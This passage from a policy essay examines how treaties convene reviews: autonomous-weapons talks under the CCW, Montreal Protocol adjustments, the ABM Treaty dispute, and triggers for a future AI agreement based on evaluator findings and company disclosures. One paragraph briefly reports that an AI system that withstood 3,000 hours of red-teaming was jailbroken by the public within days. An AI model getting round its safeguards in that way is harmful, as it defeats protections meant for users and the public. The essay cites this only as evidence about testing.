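The same convening and decision rules applied to mines and blinding lasers. But armies depended on mines and had laid tens of millions of them, while few had plans for blinding lasers. The blinding-laser protocol also did not ban range-finders and other military lasers, even if they blind someone incidentally. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a conference can act before a weapon spreads, but weaker evidence that it can do so when major powers want the weapon.

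### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were already meeting every year and holding a review conference every five years when they took up autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They agreed in November 2013 to start talks and held the first session in May 2014. The 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, but the 2021 conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty.

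In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft elements were already good enough to begin negotiations. The group adopted the elements a year later. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* calls the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

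The elements describe the weapons and call for a responsible human chain of command and for states to limit the targets, duration and area of an operation. Under them, responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law because it could not agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

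The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with rival plans for the next steps. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the most ambitious plan, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. 日本時事新聞 compares the plans with the final decision.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
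| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029; report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

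The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the parties decide by consensus, the supporters' numbers gave them little leverage.

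Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed. The majority gave up "protocol" in stages and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

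Under the mandate adopted on 21 November, the expert group has two years to write an instrument that spells out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. Its first sessions are in March and August 2027. The chair will report on progress to the parties that November, and the group's report is due in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of a text. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

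The parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding and whether it will prohibit anything. The experts are to recommend its legal form in their 2028 report, which they must adopt by consensus. The parties must then agree by consensus on what to do with the report, so a government that opposes a protocol can block it at either stage. The group will meet for 20 days over two years, although the seven states wanted more than 20 days in 2027 alone.

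Even if the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028, it would not enter into force until August 2031 if it took as long as the one on lasers. That would be almost 18 years after they agreed to start talking. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists quoted in the same report believe that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used to a limited extent in war.

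The schedule helped somewhat here, because the conference date gave the 2023 mandate an end point and forced governments to choose what came next. A request trigger would have added little, because the parties never lacked a meeting at which to act. The need for consensus held them up, since states disagree about whether new law is needed at all. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The assembly can pass such a resolution by majority, but it can't make the five opposing states comply.

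### Ozone and the power to adjust

Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have tightened its binding rules several times without having to ratify the changes. This counts against the American argument about flexibility, which relies on binding rules being slow to change.

Two provisions make this possible. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Three standing panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The third includes engineers from the industries concerned, who know which substitutes work.

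Article 2(9) then lets the parties adjust the limits on any substance the treaty already lists. A government must circulate its proposal through the secretariat six months before the meeting. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, which since the early 1990s has also required separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government considering blocking consensus knows that the others could outvote it.

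The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from mid-1998. The protocol's first assessment panels reported in 1989 that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century even if every country complied. In June 1990, the parties met in London and changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000. They also agreed to review the controls again in 1992, two years sooner than the review clause, Article 6, required.

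By late 1991, the scientific panel had found ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors. The parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Copenhagen in November 1992 and brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1 January 1996, with exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010. The adjustment took effect in September 1993. In a little over five years, the parties had moved from a 50% cut to a near-total ban, all at scheduled meetings.

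Adding a new chemical to the list is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At four meetings, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the two routes can be compared directly.

| Meeting | Months until the adjustments took effect | Months until the amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 | 19 |
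| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 | 26 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 | 27 |

The adjustments took effect nine to 19 months sooner than the amendments, and their advantage was larger than that gap suggests. The amendments took effect once 20 states had ratified them, so many parties were not yet bound by them, but the adjustments already applied to every party.

The Montreal Protocol's fast adjustment procedure covers only substances already on the treaty's list. The parties therefore couldn't use it to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Small island states proposed an amendment in 2009, and the parties adopted one in Kigali in October 2016, which took effect in January 2019. The fast procedure works when a known substance turns out to be worse than expected, but it could not handle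 a new substance that came into use because the treaty had succeeded.

### What the faster cases shared

The laser protocol and the CFC adjustments both rested on expert work that was finished before the diplomats met. The ozone treaty's expert panels are permanent, so nobody has to persuade governments to create one each time the evidence changes. The ICRC organized the expert work on lasers without a mandate from the convention. Members of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons speak for governments and adopt their report by consensus, so a state that dislikes a finding can keep it out.

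In both cases, delegates also had a narrow question to decide. In Copenhagen they had to choose a year and a percentage for substances the parties had already defined, and in Vienna they had to decide about one weapon with one purpose. Negotiators in the talks on autonomous weapons have had to settle what the weapon is, whether existing law already covers it and what form new rules should take, and a government can delay agreement on any of these questions by reopening another.

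Only the ozone treaty gave a meeting the power to bind all the parties without ratification. The laser protocol took 33 months to enter into force, but the delay did little harm because the main military programme had already ended. Negotiators could not safely rely on that with a technology that companies and armies were racing to build.

These features explain only part of the difference. The ozone parties also had substitutes within reach, few producers, and trade restrictions that made it costly to stay outside the treaty. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Without those advantages, a two-thirds vote might have driven dissatisfied governments out of the treaty, as fixed ratios eventually drove Japan out of the naval treaties in the 1930s. But the adjustment power also mattered, because the same parties, with the same panels and the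 same industry, took about two years to bring an amendment into force and less than one for an adjustment.

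## Who decides that a qualifying event has happened?

A treaty with an event trigger needs a way to decide whether the event has happened. Drafters can set a measurable threshold, or they can leave the judgement to a panel of experts, any single party or a set fraction of the parties. Under the ozone treaty, expert panels report on a schedule, so nobody has to rule that the science has changed enough to justify a meeting.

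### Four ways to pull a trigger

| What pulls the trigger | Who can block it | Who can abuse it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured threshold | Whoever controls the test or the data | A developer that keeps its scores just under the line | The measure stops tracking the danger |
| An expert panel | Governments that choose the members or withhold evidence | Governments that appoint loyal experts | The experts split, or lack access to what matters |
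| One party's declaration | Nobody | Any party with a grievance | So many meetings that governments stop taking them seriously |
| A set fraction of the parties | Enough parties to leave the rest short of the number | A bloc large enough to reach the number alone | Support arrives late or never |

A number is easy to check once everyone trusts it, but it may measure the wrong thing. Finke considers this problem in setting conditions for relaxing a cap on AI training, and finds that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose. With a review trigger, a company that feared tighter rules would try to stay below the threshold.

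Test results also depend on who does the testing. Finke describes a system built to resist misuse, which testers attacked for 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have seemed safer under a treaty threshold based on the first trial than under one based on the second.

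Counting accidents and misuse instead could trigger reviews too often and leave the process open to manipulation. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a clause requiring a meeting after any incident would have required about one a day. The database attributed 211 of the incidents to malicious actors, and Finke warns that someone could stage incidents to keep restrictions in place. A government could also stage them to force a review.

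A panel can weigh evidence that a single number would miss, but how well this works depends on the question the parties ask. If they asked how likely a catastrophe is overall, the experts might be more cautious than the governments or weigh unemployment against loss of control differently. Finke expects governments to see this as a limit on their sovereignty. Governments would object less to a narrower technical question, but it might leave out the development that turns out to matter.

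Letting one party declare that a qualifying event has happened makes the trigger hardest to block, but also easiest to misuse. Finke rates withdrawal clauses based on "extraordinary events" low on accuracy and verifiability, and high only on preserving sovereignty. A disputed declaration does less harm if it only leads to a meeting. For example, NATO's members did not have to accept Russia's account of the CFE Treaty's problems before the 2007 conference on the treaty opened.

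Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability for conditions that relax a limit. Verifiability should probably come first for a trigger that only opens a meeting. Delegates can correct a mistaken reading once they meet, but if they cannot agree whether the threshold has been reached, they may never meet.

### Missed events and false alarms

Any trigger can miss a real event or convene the parties over a false one, and a rule that reduces one error usually increases the other. Suppose an agreement has nine parties. Each has a 50% chance of requesting a conference after a real event and a 10% chance after a false one, and each decides independently. If p is the chance that a party acts, the chance that at least k of the nine do so is

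Σ C(9, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 9.

The last column below also assumes that ten false events occur for every real one.

| Requests needed | Real events that lead to a conference | False events that lead to a conference | Share of conferences about a real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 98% | 23% | 30% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

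The best rule depends on how many needless conferences the parties would accept to catch one more real event. With ten false events for each real one, lowering the threshold from four requests to three adds about three needless conferences for each additional real event caught. Lowering it from three to two adds about 24, and from two to one about 220. The three-party rule is therefore best if a missed event does as much harm as between three and 24 needless conferences. If the event is an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic, a government could reasonably accept a two-party or even a one-party rule.

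Needless conferences may also do more harm as they accumulate. Ministers who have attended several may send junior officials to the next, even though that one may be important.

Some events missed at first are recognized later, because the danger persists and the parties can reconsider. If they made a fresh decision three months later with the same odds, they would have recognized 99% of real events under the three-party rule. The chance of convening on a false event would also rise, to 10%, if the false alarm lasted those three months.

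### Why states' judgements are not independent

Governments don't judge events independently. They read the same published evaluations, and allies share intelligence and agree on positions before announcing them. A small state may avoid signing a request that would anger a country it depends on for trade or defence. Each government also watches the others, because the first to sign risks retaliation and joining is safer once many have signed.

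The figures change considerably if parties coordinate. Suppose the nine parties form three blocs of three, and each bloc decides as one, with the same 50% chance of requesting a review after a real event and 10% chance after a false one. One-party and three-party rules then give identical results, because any bloc that acts supplies three requests. Both trigger a review for 88% of real events and 27% of false ones. For the three-party rule, that is five times the earlier rate of false alarms. A five-party rule needs two blocs, so it still triggers a review for 50% of real events, but its false alarms rise from 0.1% to 2.8%. If all nine parties acted together, every threshold would trigger a review for 50% of real events and 10% of false ones.

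Real alliances are less tidy than the blocs in this example, but the effect is realistic. In the CFE dispute, 22 of the 30 parties negotiated from a single draft, so counting each party's view separately would have greatly overstated the number of separate opinions.

If all nine governments wait for the same evaluator's report, and the evaluator misses one real event in five, even a one-party rule catches no more than 80% of real events. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, so the parties would need a second source that does not miss the same events.

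### How fractions behave at different sizes

One third of about 190 parties is 64 states, while one third of nine is three. If 190 governments each independently had a 50% chance of acting on a real event and a 10% chance of acting on a false alarm, they would almost never miss a real event or convene on a false alarm, because individual errors would average out. Large treaties do not work this well, which further suggests that governments do not act independently.

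General reluctance to act also affects a large treaty much more than a small one. Many members of a large treaty have no AI industry, little technical staff and no reason to offend a major power. If the chance that each party acts on a real event fell from 50% to 25%, the chance of reaching a one-third threshold would drop from 91% to 40% among nine parties, but from almost certain to less than 1% among 190. A fixed fraction that worked for one event could therefore fail for another that governments found slightly more awkward to raise. Lobbying can overcome this reluctance, as it did for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it takes time.

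Fractional thresholds also give odd results when a treaty has few parties, because they must be rounded up to a whole number of states. One third of nine parties is three, but if a tenth party joins, the threshold becomes four. With three parties, a single state meets the threshold.

In an agreement between two powers, any fraction required to call a meeting means either one state or both. With the same odds, letting either state call a meeting would lead to one for 75% of real events and 19% of false ones. Requiring both would lower those figures to 25% and 1%, but it would also give a veto to the state whose conduct is most likely to be in question. Two powers that want something in between have to involve another body, such as a joint commission or an outside panel.

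### The quarrel over "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. It restricted defences against long-range missiles, which at the time meant interceptor missiles guided by radar. The negotiators knew that lasers or other inventions might one day do the same job. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, made specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles" subject to discussion and agreement. The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission where they could discuss such limits.

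President Reagan began a large missile-defence programme in 1983, and some of its most ambitious ideas were to use lasers and particle beams in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the argument for this reading.

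The dispute was about which technologies the treaty covered. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued that the definition covered only those components, because Agreed Statement D would otherwise have been unnecessary. On his reading, Article V did not apply to lasers, and Agreed Statement D restricted only their deployment.

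Defenders of the traditional reading answered that "currently" meant the list described 1972 technology, and that Article V therefore banned space-based defences of every kind. On this view, Agreed Statement D still had a use because it dealt with new technologies for fixed, land-based systems, which Article V left both sides free to develop.

Under each reading, the duty to discuss arose at a different stage. The traditional reading required the United States to get the treaty amended before it tested a laser in orbit. Under Sofaer's reading, it could finish testing and discuss limits only when it wanted to deploy. By then it would have spent most of the money and been much less willing to accept limits.

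The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, and so did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but the programme would keep to the traditional one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that Sofaer was wrong, and Congress restricted funds for tests that the traditional reading did not allow. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Finke recounts that President George W. Bush had argued before the withdrawal that the treaty hindered defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states.

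Either government could raise the matter in the commission, and the treaty also provided for a joint review every five years. But nobody outside the two governments could rule on what the treaty covered, and in practice it was Congress that restrained American testing.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop progress from better data and algorithms. If a new method produced a large advance under the cap, some parties would call it a qualifying event and others would say the agreement didn't cover it. A clause requiring discussion of any large advance, whatever the method, would avoid part of this dispute.

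### Evidence inside companies

The parties to the ABM Treaty disagreed about a text they could both read, but parties to an AI agreement may also disagree about facts that only a company can see. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details of the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much inside access can affect an estimate. According to Mowshowitz, recent unreleased models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A panel of well-informed experts without inside access might therefore have told the parties that nothing unusual was happening.

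Inside access also left some questions open. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold like one treaty drafters might write. Under one of its two tests, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress from AI-assisted research, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to accelerate further if it continues. Although the threshold looks like a single number, someone has to judge the baseline, the cause and the future trend.

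The answers differed throughout the second half of 2026. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

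METR published its wider assessment on 5 November, but its main estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was above or below two. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

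These judgements can all be reasonable, because some concern one model and others the whole company. But a treaty with the same wording could have triggered a review in July, on 10 November or not at all. The two dates are almost four months apart, and the time horizons METR measures nearly double in that time.

A threshold based on forecasts lets the parties act sooner than one based on benchmarks, which record progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in an amended filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But forecasts are harder to check. Zinner points out that METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Other governments would have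 to take a declaration based on such forecasts, or a denial, largely on trust.

### Who gains from denying or declaring an event

A country that leads in AI has strong reasons to deny that a qualifying event has happened. A review might tighten limits while the country is ahead, and proving what its models can do might help rivals copy them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions. But a leading country might declare an event if it hoped to keep its advantage by freezing everyone's capabilities at current levels.

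A laggard, by contrast, may be tempted to declare an event even on thin evidence, to slow the leader down or get a look at its methods. It may prefer to say nothing if it expects to catch up soon or its companies rely on the leader's released models. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A laggard that far behind would have to rely on intelligence, leaks or the leader's word until its own models reached the same level.

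Companies also have mixed motives. Anthropic's statement came nine days before its shares began trading. Companies can be sued for omissions from a prospectus, which encourages disclosure, but evidence of fast progress may also attract investors. The statement may well be sincere, and METR's findings support it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is from the company's incentives alone.

Silence from the leader in a technology is a poor sign that a qualifying event has happened. In "Good News and Bad News" (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who loses nothing by proving how good a product is. The seller of the best product will show the proof. Buyers then assume that every silent seller has something worse, so the next best seller gains by showing proof too, and this continues until only the seller of the worst product stays silent. The same reasoning works poorly for treaty parties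 because a leader does lose something by disclosing. It might stay silent to protect its methods even if it has nothing alarming to hide, and rivals may not know whether it has run the relevant tests.

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and low thresholds

Outside evaluators are the most developed remedy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. In May 2026, METR (2026) also disagreed with one of these companies, judging that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey was too weak to show much about the risk.

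The arrangement is voluntary, though. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked a finding could decline the next request for access. Evaluators working for a treaty body would need a right of access that no company or host government could withdraw.

Evaluators might not need to publish much. METR, for example, could freely share its highest-level conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions. A credible finding that an event has probably happened is enough to call a meeting. Delegates would need to see more of the evidence when deciding what to do.

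Whistleblowers can reveal an event that a company or government wants to hide from evaluators. California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Such laws help much less if the employee's own government wants to keep the secret. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, for 18 years after he revealed details of its nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. An employee may see only part of a project and misjudge it, so a whistleblower's report is a better reason for an inspection than for a full conference.

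Drafters can also set a low threshold for holding a meeting and a high one for changing obligations. A leader then has less reason to deny that an event has happened, because admitting it commits the leader only to a discussion. False alarms also take up less time if the meetings are short. A one-party rule might require 220 needless meetings to catch one more event. If each meeting lasted a day, together they would take up as many working days as eleven four-week review conferences. That is still a lot for small delegations, and a government could use even a one-day meeting to air an unrelated grievance.

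A low threshold does not give the parties access to the evidence, however. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case against publication but arguing that it did not rule out confidential disclosure. He asked for a private copy by 11 December. Parties to an AI agreement would be in a stronger position if they settled the terms of confidential access before anyone needed it.

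## Who sets the agenda, and how do unrelated disputes get in?

A government can raise an unrelated grievance at almost any meeting. How much damage this can do depends largely on how broad the agenda is and whether the delegates need consensus.

### Broad and single-item agendas

At a scheduled conference, the parties usually review the whole treaty. For the NPT, that includes disarmament, inspections, nuclear power and regional security, so delegates can legitimately raise almost any dispute that involves nuclear weapons or reactors. The disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran entered the last three conferences this way, and a chair would have struggled to rule any of them out of order.

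The consensus rule makes such a dispute worth raising, because a state with little influence over a war can still withhold its consent to the final text until it gets something in return. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, judged that most well-publicised attempts to link issues came from governments trying to use bargaining or veto power from one area in another.

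A state that requests a conference usually also chooses what it will discuss. The 2018 chemical weapons session had a single agenda item, upholding the ban, which no member could openly oppose. The disputed question of naming attackers came up only in the British draft decision. A state can also put several complaints into one request, as Russia did under the CFE Treaty in 2007, so a requested meeting isn't always narrow.

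### How a broad agenda helps and hurts

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering two proposals. Stricter inspections would make A better off by 5 and B worse off by 2, while a technology-sharing programme would make B better off by 5 and A worse off by 2. Each state blocks any text that leaves it worse off.

| Text | Value to A | Value to B | Result under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | +5 | −2 | B blocks it |
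| Technology sharing only | −2 | +5 | A blocks it |
| Both | +3 | +3 | Both accept it |

A meeting that covers both proposals can succeed, even though a meeting on either one alone fails. Two single-item meetings in a row would work only if the state that gave way at the first trusted the other to give way at the second.

Now suppose inspections are worth 3 to each state, and the second issue is a recent war. A loses 4 if the conference's text criticises its conduct in the war. B loses 4 if the text reviews the whole treaty but omits that criticism.

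| Text | Value to A | Value to B | Result under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, at a single-item meeting | +3 | +3 | Both accept it |
| Full review with the criticism | −1 | +3 | A blocks it |
| Full review without the criticism | +3 | −1 | B blocks it |

The single-item meeting succeeds because nobody expects a text on inspections to mention the war, so B loses nothing when the text leaves the war out. At the full review, the dispute over the war blocks a measure that both states want. They might still adopt it if B offered A a concession worth between 1 and 3 on another topic, and a broad agenda makes such a concession easier to find. But if each state stood to lose 7 over the war, neither could offer the other enough.

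A longer text also gives delegations more to object to. Suppose each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of provoking an objection that nobody can resolve. The NPT draft had 93 operative paragraphs before its third revision in 2026 and 45 afterwards, so its chance of failing would have dropped from 61% to 36%. In practice, objections concentrate on a few paragraphs, so shortening a text helps only if the chair can remove those.

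### Does linking issues help states agree?

Studies of only successful negotiations cannot show whether linking issues makes agreement more likely, because failed talks may have included the same offers. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, therefore combined records of failed alliance talks in Europe between 1860 and 1945 with a database of alliances that states did form. He matched similar negotiations with and without an offer to link issues. In an earlier analysis of the same period, an offer to add an economic element raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Similarly, in American trade talks with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999, both opened their farm markets further when the negotiations formally tied agriculture to industrial goods.

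These negotiations involved few governments, which could choose what to link. At a review conference, the mandate links the issues whether or not the parties see a useful trade. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), Conconi and Perroni modelled a similar requirement, that an agreement cover several subjects, and found that it makes cooperation easier in some cases, has no effect in others and can also hinder it. In the model in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, linkage may bring more countries into one agreement but reduce cooperation on the issue tied to it.

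States can also trade concessions across meetings. *Levels of Linkage* reports that EU members often reach consensus even when a qualified majority would be enough, and considers trades within and across agreements as explanations. EU ministers meet often, so a government that gives way one month can expect a favour soon afterwards. Parties that meet every five years, or at a single special session, would have to rely on contacts elsewhere for such trades.

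### Fixed dates as focal points

A scheduled date can help reform because governments can expect others to be ready to negotiate then. Michael Manulak, a political scientist who has represented Canada in security negotiations, calls such a moment a temporal focal point. In his book *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022), he compares reform to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together and anyone who tries alone wastes the effort. A government has to study the options, settle disputes between ministries and get cabinet approval before it can negotiate seriously. If this preparation takes 2 units of effort and a successful reform is worth 6, preparing is worthwhile only when the government sees at least a one-in-three chance that enough others will prepare too. A well-known date can raise the government's estimate above that level.

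Manulak (2022), in *What'll it take to Reform the United Nations*, draws on archives in several countries and dozens of interviews to study more than 50 years of environmental diplomacy. He reports that governments concluded more than a third of global environmental conventions in two two-year bursts, in the early 1970s and early 1990s. An even spread over 50 years would have put 8% in those four years. The bursts came around the 1972 Stockholm conference and the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, and he finds no sudden environmental shock behind either. Diplomats chose 1992 mainly because it was the twentieth anniversary of Stockholm. At Rio, ideas they had discussed without result since 1987 became institutions, and the process produced three conventions.

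An anniversary doesn't create a wish for change, however. Governments also met in Nairobi in 1982, ten years after Stockholm, and left the institutions almost as they were, despite the efforts of the UN Environment Programme's director. Manulak (2022), in *UNEP and the 1982 Nairobi Conference*, attributes this to weak incentives for reform. The end of the Cold War may also explain part of the burst in the early 1990s. An estimate of how much dates matter would have to include the anniversaries that passed without result.

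A focal point, as Manulak defines it, must have a specific date, be conspicuous and be unusual. A review conference held every five years meets the first two conditions but becomes less unusual each time. Annual conferences would shorten the review lag, but governments might prepare less seriously for each one when the next is only a year away. The NPT's twenty-fifth anniversary in 1995, which Manulak cites as a focal point, probably added little because the treaty's 25-year term forced a decision that year anyway.

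### Deadlines in bargaining

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline. In one sample of lawsuits, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Manulak argues that a known end point lets governments plan the order of their concessions, whereas in open-ended talks they hold back their real positions.

Too short a deadline can prevent agreement. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey bargained in pairs over a salary budget and got nothing if they failed to agree. The experimenters gave each pair two plausible fair splits, an equal one and one that favoured whoever had done better in a quiz. With ten minutes to bargain, 4.5% of pairs failed to agree. The failure rate rose to 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds, although even the most hurried pairs had time for several offers. Time pressure did more harm when the first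 proposals were far apart. Most earlier experiments had found that time pressure made people concede more, so its effect seems to depend on how far apart the bargainers start.

The result suggests that a treaty with a 15-day convening rule should at least let delegates extend a conference once it opens. But students dividing money are a poor model for diplomats with instructions from home, and students who missed the deadline lost their whole share, whereas the treaty survives a failed review conference.

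### Disasters and bursts of change

A disaster can draw governments' attention even when no review is scheduled. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". These are sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In the United States, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year legislative deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland found that the political response varied with the kind of disaster, so treaty drafters can't assume that every accident will produce agreement.

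Most changes in world affairs are gradual and give governments no natural moment to respond together, according to *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, the introduction to Manulak's book. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 provided such a moment, although emissions had been accumulating for decades. Even a large shock may not be enough, and Manulak points to the 2008 financial crisis and the coronavirus pandemic, neither of which led to major reform of the UN.

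International organisations more generally also seem to change in bursts. *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) found that long periods with little change in the agenda alternated with short periods of dramatic change in all five organisations studied: the UN, the European Union, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. According to the 2016 draft by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, they used keywords to sort 18,523 decisions from 1980 to 2015 by topic, then calculated how each topic's share of the total changed from year to year.

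The main statistic, L-kurtosis, is higher when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. It would be 0.123 if the changes followed a normal curve, but among the five it ranged from 0.228 for the EU to 0.355 for the UN. Earlier research on laws and bills in Belgium, Denmark and the United States found values between 0.25 and 0.29, so national politics also moves in bursts.

The pattern was stronger in organisations with more "institutional friction", an index built from their decision rules, number of members and differences among members. The correlation was 0.93, but it rests on only five organisations, and decision rules were the component least clearly related to the pattern. The researchers measured how much attention governments gave a topic, which is a weak guide to how strongly they acted on it. All five organisations meet regularly, so a fixed schedule evidently doesn't ensure steady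 adjustment. A large treaty that works by consensus would probably also change rarely and in big steps.

### Is triggered review more politicised?

Critics of triggered review could argue that it brings governments together when they are angriest. A request for review often implies an accusation, and a government that expects condemnation will prepare a defence instead of an honest account of what went wrong. Delegates may also write rules to prevent the accident they have just seen and neglect more likely ones. However, some apparent overreaction may be a late correction. Theorists of punctuated change expect a large step after long inaction.

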